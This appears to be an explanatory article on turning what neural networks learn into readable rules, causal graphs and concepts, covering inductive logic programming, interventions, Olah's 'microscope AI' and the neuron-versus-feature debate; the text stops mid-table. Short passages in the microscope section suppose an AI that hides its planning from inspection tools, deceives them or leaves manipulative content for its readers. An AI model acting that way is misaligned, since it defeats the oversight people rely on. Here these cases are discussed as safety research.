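# Turning what machine-learning models know into rules and causal explanations that people can use

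## What rules, causal graphs and trained models are

Knowledge extraction tries to restate what a machine-learning model that predicts well has learned in a form that people can read, check and apply. This form may be a set of logical rules, a short program, an equation or a claim about what causes what. Much of the interest comes from science, where some models predict things for which people have no adequate theory. King (2026) observes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that deep neural networks often predict accurately without the explicit symbolic theories that scientists have traditionally favoured. King's most prominent example is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. A public database offers predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, but it doesn't provide a principle of folding that a biologist could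 apply by hand to another protein.

### Weights and activations

AlphaFold 2 is a neural network, as are most of the models people now want to learn from. A network consists of many units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as replacing any negative result with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input, and it passes to the next layer.

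The weights start out random. Training runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times. When training stops, the weights stay fixed and contain whatever the network has retained from its examples, while activations still change with every input. Nobody writes a particular fact into a particular weight. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) similarly explains that developers of large models design the rules of training but not the behaviours that result, and end up with billions of connections that nobody can easily decipher.

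Trained networks are hard to interpret partly because of their size, but also because a single weight has no meaning on its own. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses the example of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its input is 784 numbers, one for each pixel of a small grey image, and its output is ten confidences, one per digit. With a single middle layer of 100 units, such a network has 79,400 weights. A person could read them all and learn almost nothing about how the network works. Suppose the weight from unit 41 in the middle layer to the output for "7" is 0.37. Activity in unit 41 then pushes the confidence for "7" up a little. But unit 41's activity depends on 784 other weights acting jointly on the pixels, and whether the push matters depends on what the other 99 units are doing. The numbering of the units is also arbitrary,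 since swapping units 41 and 42 along with all their connections changes the list of weights but none of the outputs.

### Rules and predicates

A rule is a statement that a conclusion holds whenever certain conditions hold. The properties and relations that a rule can mention, such as "parent of", are predicates. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, illustrate both with a family tree:

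```
p(X,Y)  if  p1(X,Z) and p1(Z,Y)
p1(X,Y) if  father(X,Y)
p1(X,Y) if  mother(X,Y)
```

The capital letters stand for any person, the predicate p1 means "parent of", and p means "grandparent of". If John is Mary's father, then p1 holds between John and Mary by the second line. If Mary is Harry's mother, then p1 holds between Mary and Harry by the third. Both conditions of the first line then hold with Mary as Z, so p holds between John and Harry.

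That derivation doesn't require knowing what p and p1 mean. This matters for extraction because a program that learns rules may introduce a useful new predicate and label it p1, leaving a person to recognise it as parenthood. Muggleton and colleagues call a predicate public if everyone in the relevant group of people already has it as part of their background knowledge, and private otherwise. A good new predicate can make definitions much shorter. Without p1, the definition of "grandparent" takes four rules, one for each combination of father and mother, and "great-grandparent" takes eight. With p1, each takes one rule plus the two lines that define p1. A rule can also refer to its own conclusion, which lets a definition cover any number of generations: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or if X is a parent of some Z who is an ancestor of Y.

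A reader can dispute a line of such a program, or test it on a case, without first understanding the rest, which they can't do with a weight in a network.

*Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) defines inductive logic programming (ILP) as machine learning whose output is a set of logical rules that generalises from training examples. An ILP system receives background knowledge, such as who is whose father or mother, and examples of a target predicate, such as "John is a grandparent of Harry" and "Mary is not a grandparent of John". It then searches for rules that connect the background knowledge to the examples.

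ILP in this form learns from data, whereas extraction starts from a trained model. An extraction method may still apply ILP, using the model's answers as examples.

### Causes and correlations

A rule can predict an outcome well and still mislead someone who uses it to try to change that outcome. For example, "If the barometer needle drops, a storm is likely" is a good predictive rule because low air pressure both lowers the needle and brings storms. But forcing the needle down with a finger does not bring a storm.

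A causal graph records this difference in a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others, meaning not through any other variable in the diagram. Correlations alone do not determine the direction of an arrow. Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, gives the example of fire and smoke. An arrow from fire to smoke and an arrow from smoke to fire can represent the same probabilities, although clearing the smoke will not put out the fire. Pearl advises asking which variable responds to which. In the barometer example, the needle and the storm both respond to air pressure, so the graph has arrows from pressure to both needle and storm, and none between needle and storm. Air pressure is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together though neither affects the other.

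Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside rather than observing it. Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, adds the condition that an intervention on the needle may affect the storm only through the needle. Lowering the air pressure over the whole region would bring the needle down, but it would not count, because pressure also affects the storm independently of the needle. Flipping a coin and pinning the needle high or low according to the result would count, because the coin flip is unrelated to the weather. In the graph, such an intervention removes the arrow from pressure to needle and leaves the other arrows in place.

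Invented numbers make the difference plain. Suppose that pressure is low on 20% of days, that storms come on 70% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days, and that the needle always follows the pressure. Someone who sees a low needle should expect a storm with probability 0.7. Someone who pins the needle low has learned nothing about the pressure, so the probability is an average over both kinds of day:

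P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22

The "do" is Pearl's notation for an intervention. The result, 0.22, is the overall rate of storms. A randomised drug trial works on the same principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives an example in which a coin flip decides who takes a drug for high blood pressure, so that education and health insurance don't affect who takes it, as they normally would.

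### What an extracted description may be about

A rule or causal graph taken from a trained model may describe the model's behaviour, meaning how its outputs depend on its inputs. It may also describe the model's mechanism, meaning the steps by which it computes those outputs, or the world that the training data came from. The same sentence can often describe any of the three, so it is easy to switch from one to another without noticing.

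*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) discusses a case in which mistaking a fact about a model for a fact about a disease would be serious. Researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on X-rays held back from training, but image-highlighting methods showed that they relied partly on laterality markers, the labels that show which side of the body is which. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the images. Swapping the markers between an infected and a healthy patient's X-rays changed the network's output much more than swapping random patches of the same size. "The marker affects the diagnosis" is therefore true of the model's behaviour but false as a statement about the disease. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so the source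 was a confounder, related to both the image's appearance and the diagnosis. At new hospitals, where that coincidence no longer held, the networks lost about half their performance.

A rule can also describe a program's behaviour correctly without describing its mechanism. Li and colleagues imagine a program that perfectly predicts the next board position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a complete table. The rule "the new mark goes in the chosen square and the other squares stay as they are" is true of the game and of the program's outputs, but the program never applies it. Researchers at OpenAI did describe a mechanism, in a small language model that has to close a string in the programming language Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They traced a handful of connections that detect the type of the opening mark and copy it to the end of the string.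 Those connections still did the task when the rest of the model was removed, and the model failed without them.

Whether one wants to explain the model or the data also determines which method to use. *Shapley values* divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs, and *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares two versions of them. When applicants wanted to know why a model had made its prediction about them, the version that changes inputs by intervention was more effective at showing them how to alter it. The other version spreads credit among correlated features, including those the model ignored. It was better for discovering which features really mattered in biological data when the model used few inputs.

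Oh and Jin argue that even a perfectly accurate model could not, even in principle, close the gap between a description of the model and a description of the world. Suppose two models both match the world on every possible input, but one computes its answers by steps that mirror the real process and the other by different steps. A researcher could describe the workings of each without error, yet only the first description would also be true of the world, and neither the model's accuracy nor the description's correctness would reveal which one that was. Researchers could build causal assumptions into the model from the start so that it can only compute along realistic lines, but Oh and Jin answer that such assumptions are themselves claims about the world, which somebody had to bring in from outside.

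The argument is sound, but it covers only what accuracy and correct description can prove by themselves. Oh and Jin accept that a description of a reliable model can supply a hypothesis worth investigating, given some support from theory or a way to test it. For someone hoping to learn from a model, a hypothesis that nobody had thought of is already useful. Intervening on the world can then separate effects that more data of the same kind cannot. If sick patients always lie differently on the X-ray table from healthy ones, no number of ordinary X-rays will separate the effect of illness from the effect of posture, but X-rays from a ward that positions everyone identically might.

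### Fidelity, accuracy and comprehensibility

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which an extracted description agrees with the model it describes. Accuracy is the share on which the description, or the model, is correct. Suppose a model labels 100 X-rays as infected or healthy and gets 80 right, and a set of extracted rules gives the same label as the model on 95 of them. The rules have a fidelity of 95%. Their accuracy could be anywhere from 75% to 85%, depending on whether the model was right or wrong in the five cases where they disagree. Rules with 100% fidelity would repeat all 20 of the model's mistakes, while rules that were always right would have a fidelity of only 80%. High fidelity therefore shows that the rules match the model closely, but not that the model is accurate. Fidelity also depends on which inputs are tested, as the later discussion of checking explains.

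Fidelity compares only outputs, so high fidelity doesn't show that an explanation correctly describes how a model works. For example, the ordinary rules of tic-tac-toe have 100% fidelity to the lookup table but misdescribe how it works. Oh and Jin use the broader word "faithfulness" for whether an explanation correctly reports what the model computes, which can include its internal steps.

A description can have high fidelity and accuracy even if nobody understands it. A complete printout of a network's weights has perfect fidelity because it reproduces every output, but it teaches a reader nothing. Muggleton and colleagues therefore define comprehensibility by a test on people, modelled on the reading tests that schools give children. Participants study a set of rules briefly, put it away and classify new cases. Their average accuracy is the measure of the rules' comprehensibility. This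 measure depends on the readers as well as the rules, so rules that are clear to programmers may score poorly with doctors.

The idea that machine learning should answer to people in this way is older than the current networks. In the 1980s the British AI researcher Donald Michie proposed to judge learning systems on two scales, how well they predict and how well people can comprehend what they have learned. In 1988 Michie turned this into three standards:

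- **Weak:** the system's predictions improve as it receives more data.
- **Strong:** the system also states what it has learned in symbolic form, for example as rules.
- **Ultra-strong:** the system also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than people do after studying the data alone.

Muggleton and colleagues attribute the 1990s definitions that kept only predictive accuracy to the fact that accuracy was easy to measure and comprehensibility was not. In their view, most modern machine learning meets the weak standard, while the strong one is still used mainly in ILP. The digit network above meets the weak standard, and an ILP system that outputs the grandparent rule meets the strong one. Whether the ILP system also meets the ultra-strong standard depends on whether people score better with the rule than with only the examples. Researchers have since made this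 comparison in human trials, with mixed results.

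## The proposal to learn from models by reading them

Michie wanted learning systems to teach people so that people would perform better. Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, wanted something similar for the sake of safety. Interpretability is the study of what trained models have learned and how they compute their outputs. Olah's proposal, microscope AI, is to train a network only to predict, look inside it to find out what it has learned, and leave people to act on the findings. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, set the proposal out after long discussions with Olah, with a warning that the text is an interpretation and may not match Olah's beliefs exactly. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

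Olah complained that AI safety researchers had simply accepted that advanced AI would take the form of agents, systems that choose and carry out actions themselves. Even so, Olah ranked microscope AI last in importance among four uses of interpretability, after checking a finished model for faults before release, designing models deliberately instead of by trial and error, and giving a model feedback on how it reached an answer.

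### Microscopes and oracles

A microscope also differs from an oracle, a system that people consult for its answers. Olah's example is Google Translate, which people use as an oracle when they paste in a French sentence to get an English one. To translate well, the network must have learned a great deal about both languages, such as which words behave alike and where adjectives go. A microscope would let people examine all of that knowledge, so a linguist could study the languages through the same network that a tourist uses to translate.

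In an earlier essay, Olah compared looking at a network's internal workings to looking through a telescope. The viewer learns something about the telescope, but the remarkable part is what they learn about the stars. Olah added that a scratch on the lens is easy to see, meaning that a network's faults tend to stand out. The COVID-19 networks are a reason for caution, because their good scores hid their reliance on laterality markers until researchers looked for it.

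### Why reading might be safer than acting

An agent that has learned a slightly wrong goal acts on that goal, whereas a model used as a microscope affects the world only through people who have read a claim drawn from it, judged the claim and decided what to do.

A further argument is that a system that doesn't model what follows from its outputs can't select them for their effect on people, and so can't set out to manipulate or deceive anyone. A network that predicts tomorrow's air pressure from today's can be accurate without representing anyone who reads the forecast, whereas a robot vacuum cleaner can't clean a floor without modelling what its motor commands will do. An oracle may or may not model the effects of its answers. Even one built to pick whichever answer will leave its user with the most accurate beliefs is choosing its words for their effect on the user.

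To get this protection, designers would have to keep training separate from reading. A network rewarded for answers that people like learns about people's reactions. If training instead rewards only the prediction of recorded data, and people build the reading tools afterwards, nothing in training connects an output with what a reader does about it. No one yet knows whether any training procedure that yields a powerful world model is safe.

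The proposal faces a difficulty because some predictions require planning. A network that predicts a chess master's next move has to search for good moves, and one that identifies a company's best strategy has to work that strategy out. It may therefore be hard, even in theory, to distinguish modelling the world from pursuing goals in it. The proposal recommends using the reading tools to check whether the network is planning toward goals of its own, and stopping training if it is. This check has to happen before the network is able to hide its planning. Hubinger similarly argues that Olah's idea of checking models before release is reliable only while the AI isn't actively trying to deceive the tools.

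Inspecting a model could also expose its readers to harmful content. Suppose that engineers train a predictor on a computer in an underground bunker, with every calculation encrypted, then cut the power, dig the machine up and examine it. A system that had developed goals of its own could still have left manipulative content on the disk. Training the network only on an abstract game, with no information about the real world, would make this less likely, but then it would learn nothing about the causes of Alzheimer's disease. The danger seems to grow with the breadth of the training data. A network trained on protein sequences can learn almost nothing about its readers, so the safety argument is much stronger for specialised scientific models than for general ones trained on most of the internet, which can learn a great deal about them.

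### Reading relations as well as features

To plan with a world model, people need both its concepts and the relations between them: what causes what, and how larger things are composed of smaller ones. In the family tree, a reader could know that a program uses a predicate for "parent of" without knowing how that predicate defines "grandparent of". Likewise, a reader could know that a weather network represents air pressure without knowing whether pinning the barometer needle would stop a storm. Ideally, people could also name a result they want and search the model for the causal pathways that lead to it.

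Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher, has proposed preparing the human side of such an interface in advance. Byrnes's *A better open-source human-legible world-model* calls for a large public web of knowledge with unambiguous labels. A separate tool would then try to match its entries with variables inside a language model. Byrnes expects the match to be fuzzy, with several entries corresponding to several variables, and doesn't know whether the approach would work. The web would also be most useful for knowledge people already have, since it can't contain an entry for a concept nobody has thought of.

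### What only the machine knows

Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, is mainly interested in concepts of that kind. *Alignment and Interpretability* (Kim, 2023) uses a diagram of two overlapping circles. Circle H contains the concepts people have, and circle M contains the concepts a machine has. People and the machine can communicate about the concepts in the overlap. The rest of M, written M − H, contains the concepts only the machine has.

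Kim's example from human life was the Korean word *jeong*, an attachment that is weaker than love, never romantic and slow to grow. A listener from another culture can't understand the concept from a one-word translation and has to learn a good deal about Korea first. Kim's example of M − H was move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players can explain the move at length afterwards, but they don't know how to generalise it to other games. Kim focuses on M − H because the potential benefits lie there, for instance in medicine and science, and because it is also the likely source of the behaviour that people are least prepared for.

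Kim's other reason is that pretending M and H are the same has gone badly. For years researchers, Kim among them, explained image networks by highlighting the pixels that supposedly mattered to an output. In 2018 Kim and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, which made its predictions meaningless, yet the highlighted images were virtually indistinguishable from those from the trained network. They later proved that a broad class of such methods can do no better than guessing whether an output rises with a feature or stays flat. In experiments on a standard set of small photographs, the methods did about as well as chance. Some did well on other data, but nobody could tell in advance which ones would.

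These failures are serious, but they are weak evidence that machines have concepts people lack. A method that gives the same picture for a trained and a random network would be a bad method even if M and H were identical. Kim's own remedy, which is to change a feature many times and observe how the output responds, requires no new concepts either. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that newer tools, even some causal analyses of a network's internal workings, can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

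Better evidence comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Kim and colleagues took concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, who then solved new positions better. The paper names three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning over knowledge that people already have, and knowledge that people don't have. People can't learn the first from a model, because they can't examine thousands of positions a second, but they can learn a new idea about sacrificing a queen.

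If a model's knowledge is new, people may have no words for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for machine concepts, so that people can use them in ordinary sentences and instructions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests letting a model teach its concepts in conversation, with examples and quizzes. It counts the teaching as successful if the learner can predict where the machine would apply the concept in new cases. This resembles the comprehension test of Muggleton and colleagues, except that the correct answers come from the machine. A learner could therefore score perfectly on a concept that is useless or false. Teaching by conversation also makes the model an oracle again, because the learner depends on what it outputs.

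### Whether microscopes can compete with agents

The most obvious objection is that people who build agents will outcompete those who build microscopes. An agent can act thousands of times while a person is still reading. Microscopes also don't help with fine motor control, or with large numbers of small decisions when paying people to make them would cost too much. Olah grants most of this, which is why he ranked the other three uses of interpretability above this one.

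Hubinger reports two modest replies. The first is that machine-learning researchers might come to value understanding over benchmark scores, and Olah had founded a journal, *Distill*, partly to reward that kind of work. The second is that a group with excellent interpretability tools and a long lead over its rivals might be able to stay with microscopes for a while, perhaps long enough to learn how to build agents safely. Both replies depend on conditions that no single developer controls. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as becoming more autonomous as well as more capable, the direction Olah hoped to avoid.

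The objection has less force where decisions are few and important. A government choosing an energy policy, or a laboratory choosing its next research programme, already spends months on the choice, so the time people need to read and understand adds little delay. The objection has the least force in basic science, where understanding is the product. Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects computers to soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand, and calls this unacceptable because the whole goal of physics is to understand. An agent that only delivered the solutions would not address Krenn's concern. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises the book excerpt, by the reporter Grace Huckins, that contains Krenn's comments.

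### Whether people can understand something so large

Olah compares complete success to decompiling. A compiler turns code that programmers can read into instructions for a machine, and a decompiler does the reverse. Decompiling a network would produce readable code that does what the network does. Olah accepts that this code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which has tens of millions of lines. But it would be faithful to the network, whereas much other interpretability work only approximates what a network does in particular cases.

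Code is easier to understand than an equally faithful printout of the weights because it has parts that make sense separately. Perhaps nobody knows the whole Linux kernel, but a programmer can read the part that handles a keyboard and ignore most of the rest. Decompiling a network would help in the same way only if the network also divides into such parts. Olah believes it does, because networks seem to learn meaningful features, and he thinks people willing to inspect every unit could find all of these features.

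Olah also expects readability to rise and fall as models improve. Very simple models, such as a formula with a few coefficients, are easy to read. Somewhat larger ones are harder to read, in Olah's view because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and represent confused ones instead. Stronger models then become clearer, and Olah found the image network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. Olah expects this to continue until roughly human level, after which the concepts stay crisp but become alien to people. A comparison of two image networks is weak evidence for the whole pattern. Hubinger suggests that the final decline might disappear if the reader had AI assistance. That may be true, but the reader would then have to trust the assistant's output, and a microscope was supposed to remove the need for such trust.

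Nobody knows how much of M is impossible for people to understand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines alien concepts as ones that affect a model's computation but that people fundamentally can't comprehend. It also presents an opposing conjecture, called explanatory optimism, that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems. If the conjecture is true, explanations exist, but they might be too long for anyone to hold in mind. When an audience member raised the problem, Kim conceded that M is too big to learn in full and that people may be unable to understand some of it. Kim concluded that researchers should choose carefully which parts to pursue.

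Choosing carefully doesn't fully answer the worry about size, because a useful network will always contain more than anyone understands, and what people leave out may matter. A network might diagnose heart disease with one broad pattern and 10,000 small exceptions. A doctor who learns the pattern has learned something true but can't vouch for the network, because its next answer may depend on an exception.

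Anyone who wants to use the network itself could have a program called a model checker prove that the entire network has some property, for example that it never recommends more than a certain dose of a drug. People would only need to understand the program that verifies the proof, which is much smaller than the proof. The feasibility of this for large networks is still a hypothesis. Such a proof would make the network safer to use, but it would not teach a doctor anything new about the drug.

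The opposite approach is to keep only the knowledge that people can understand. People learn from the network and apply what they learned, without using the network itself. The 10,000 exceptions no longer pose a risk, because nobody runs the network on patients, but whatever accuracy they contributed is lost. The microscope proposal looks more promising for learning how something works (a world model) than for matching a machine's skill at choosing actions (a policy). The rules of Go, for example, fit on a page and fully describe how the game works, while the best way to play it is far beyond what any person understands.

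### Microscopes in science

Microscope AI has remained a side interest within AI safety. By 2025 it was one of several applications on the agenda of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that studies networks' internal computations. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues examines whether understanding models makes them safer. It distinguishes six research orientations, none of which is named microscope AI, and lists false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks.

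The idea has also found supporters among people who work on scientific models. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has observed that the patterns AI predicts in DNA and protein data are often hard for people to understand and give them no biological insight. The interpretability company Goodfire predicts in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that extracting insights from superhuman models will become one of the main ways of doing science, though Goodfire has a commercial interest in that future. AMIR Lab's *AI as Biology's Digital Microscope* applies Olah's microscope metaphor to a method that traces computations inside protein models to find the parts of a protein that matter for its function.

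In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (November 2026) applied this approach to three medical models that convert a patient's abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results into long lists of numbers. They trained further networks to re-express these lists as 4,285 separate features, then tested each feature against 141 diseases that patients developed one to four years after the scan. Of the roughly 604,000 feature-disease pairs, 4,463 passed a very strict statistical threshold. These pairs involved 397 features, which the researchers call concepts and tried to describe in words.

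One concept corresponded to liver cirrhosis and swollen veins. Each one-standard-deviation increase in its activation multiplied the odds of later liver cancer by 2.45. Doctors already knew of this link, so the finding is mainly a check that the method works. The researchers then applied the same features, without retraining, to other patients. Among 3,667 held-back patients, 69% of the associations recurred, and among 17,224 patients at another site, 74% did. At a third site, in a different state, 55% of the associations they could test recurred. Testing on other patients protects well against the dead-salmon problem, because a pattern that arose by chance in one group would rarely recur in another.

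Some of the concepts may be new to medicine, or at least not routinely recorded. Radiologists' reports did not consistently mention nearly half of the high-risk concepts that came from images. Holland and colleagues also compared their ten best concepts for each disease with the ten best markers from published research. In patients from the other groups, 65% of the associations for the concepts recurred, compared with 41% of those for the published markers.

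In this study, the models supplied only the concepts, and the associations came from patients' records. The researchers therefore found something closer to a set of useful predicates than to rules read out of a network. The associations are also not causal claims. Some concepts represented tubes and drains, which mark a patient as already ill. When the researchers adjusted for the confounders they had measured, many associations that reflected general illness became weaker. An association that recurs at every hospital may still come from a confounder that no hospital recorded.

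## Finding the concepts that rules will refer to

People can understand a rule only if they understand its predicates. A reader who doesn't know what units 12, 47 and 80 of a network respond to can't dispute the rule "the photo shows a bedroom if units 12 and 47 are active and unit 80 is not", or apply it to a photo without running the network. To get readable rules from a network, people therefore have to find parts of it that can serve as predicates, decide when each one counts as true, and name it, since meaningful names can affect how well people use a rule.

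### Neurons, directions and learned features

The simplest candidate is a single unit, which researchers usually call a neuron. A neuron produces a number for every input, and a threshold is enough to turn that number into a predicate. For example, "neuron 12 is active" might be true whenever the neuron's activation is above 0.5.

Some neurons are hard to use in rules because they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The standard example, from Anthropic (2023), is a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. As a predicate, it would mean "cat face or car front", which is an odd condition for a rule.

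A direction in activation space can sometimes separate concepts that single neurons mix. The activations of a layer with n neurons form a list of n numbers, or a point in a space with n dimensions. A direction gives each neuron a weight, and an input's score is the weighted sum of its activations. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and cat faces produce the activations (2, 1) while car fronts produce (1, 2). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the direction (1, −0.5) scores 1.5 for cat faces and 0 for car fronts, and (−0.5, 1) scores 0 for cat faces and 1.5 for car fronts.

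One way to find a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a label, such as "contains a cat", from a layer's activations. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, liken probes to thermometers inserted into a network and point out that detecting information in a layer doesn't explain how the network uses it. Training a probe also requires examples that people have labelled, so probes can only find concepts that people already have.

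A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It re-expresses each list of activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are above zero for any one input, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from those features. With a for the activations and f for the features:

```
f = max(0, W·a + b)
rebuilt a = D·f + c
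penalty = (squared distance between a and rebuilt a) + λ × (sum of the features)
```

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the penalty small. The number λ sets the trade-off between rebuilding the activations accurately and having fewer active features. Each column of D is the direction that one feature adds to the rebuilt activations. Researchers usually fix the length of these columns, because training could otherwise reduce the second part of the penalty by shrinking the features and enlarging D. They then name a feature by looking at the inputs on which it is most active.

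Researchers look for more features than neurons because of a hypothesis called superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes it from polysemanticity, the observation that many neurons respond to unrelated things. Superposition is one explanation for this, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. This can work if few features are active at once, because they then rarely interfere. The two-neuron example has polysemanticity without superposition because it has only two concepts.

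Rules over autoencoder features describe the network less directly than rules over neurons do, because the features belong to a second model that only approximately reconstructs the network's activations. Autoencoders can also score well on the usual summary measures when the underlying network has random weights, so a good score doesn't show that the features reflect what the network learned in training.

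### The dispute over neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that the field had given up on neurons by mistake. Cammarata, who had studied InceptionV1's neurons with Olah in 2019, now thinks that its last layers looked incoherent because of flaws in its design and weak tools. After ordinary design improvements, with no change in the network's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a single neuron covered many kinds of car in the smaller ones, while separate neurons covered particular kinds in the larger ones. Under superposition, one would expect a small network to combine cars with something unrelated.

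Cammarata's rough estimate for the open language model Qwen3-32B is that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) have one main function, another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. If the estimate is right, each neuron supplies up to two predicates, "strongly positive" and "strongly negative", and a method that ignored the activation's sign would confuse them.

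Cammarata says the estimate depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. Early in training, one neuron detected the letters "iy". It later came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this growth recursive generalization and thinks it explains most of the apparent polysemanticity that remains. Knowing the history makes the neuron understandable, but someone writing a rule still has to choose a name for it, and a reader given only the name "iy" would apply the rule wrongly.

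*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of its many subnetworks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in those subnetworks to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used the descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage.

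The test behind that 95% was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. A description such as "Colorado" will distinguish a passage about Denver from a random one even if the neuron also fires for Utah. A predicate in a rule must also be right about near misses like Utah. Tigges and colleagues found a Colorado neuron with a rare second role involving tornadoes, and a rule that called it "Colorado" would fail in those cases.

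Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, in which they studied both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. They identified these additions with the J-lens, a technique from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, that shows which concepts a model is ready to put into words. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

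This is compatible with neurons that fire on unrelated inputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John at all. Whether a description of the neuron's inputs or of its output makes the better predicate depends on the rule. "Adds the name John" is clear and useful in a rule about what the model will write next, but nearly useless in a rule about what a text is about.

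Other researchers were already moving back towards neurons before the essay. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described with as few active neurons as autoencoder features. However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in the image network AlexNet, neurons explain less, and less clearly, than principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. But AlexNet is an old design, and Cammarata claims that newer designs made neurons cleaner, so this result is only weak evidence against that claim.

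The critics quoted in the press doubted that much had changed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal workings. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) noted that people wanted interpretability largely to predict how models behave in unfamiliar situations. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may not hold in those situations.

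The number of neurons that models use is a serious problem for anyone who wants readable rules. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more neurons. The number also rose with size in all four families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models. Even if every neuron had a perfect one-word label, nobody could read a rule with 286,000 conditions. A particular behaviour may depend on far fewer neurons, but someone has to find out which ones.

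A handful of neurons is enough for some uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons to detect harmful text without using labelled training examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. That is about what one would expect of a predicate that is easy to build and read but doesn't quite match the category people have in mind.

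Anthropic's interpretability team had been one of the main supporters of trying to name everything in a large model by decomposing it into interpretable components. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted away from this long-term agenda and towards work that could help safety within about 18 months.

### From image filters to a rule about bedrooms

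Small image classifiers need fewer predicates, and researchers have turned their activations into written rules. One system that does this is NeSyFOLD, which Parth Padalkar, Huaduo Wang and Gopal Gupta introduced in 2023 and which Sawant and Krejčí include in their review. It works on convolutional networks, whose basic parts are filters. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network slides across the whole image, producing a grid of activations that shows where the pattern appeared and how strongly.

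NeSyFOLD starts from a trained network and uses the filters in its last convolutional layer. For each photo, it reduces each filter's grid to a single number that measures the overall strength of the response. It then sets a threshold for each filter, based on the average and spread of that filter's numbers over the training photos. Any number above the threshold becomes true and any other becomes false. With invented numbers, and thresholds of 5, 3 and 4, the result might look like this:

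| Photo | Filter 12 | Filter 47 | Filter 80 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
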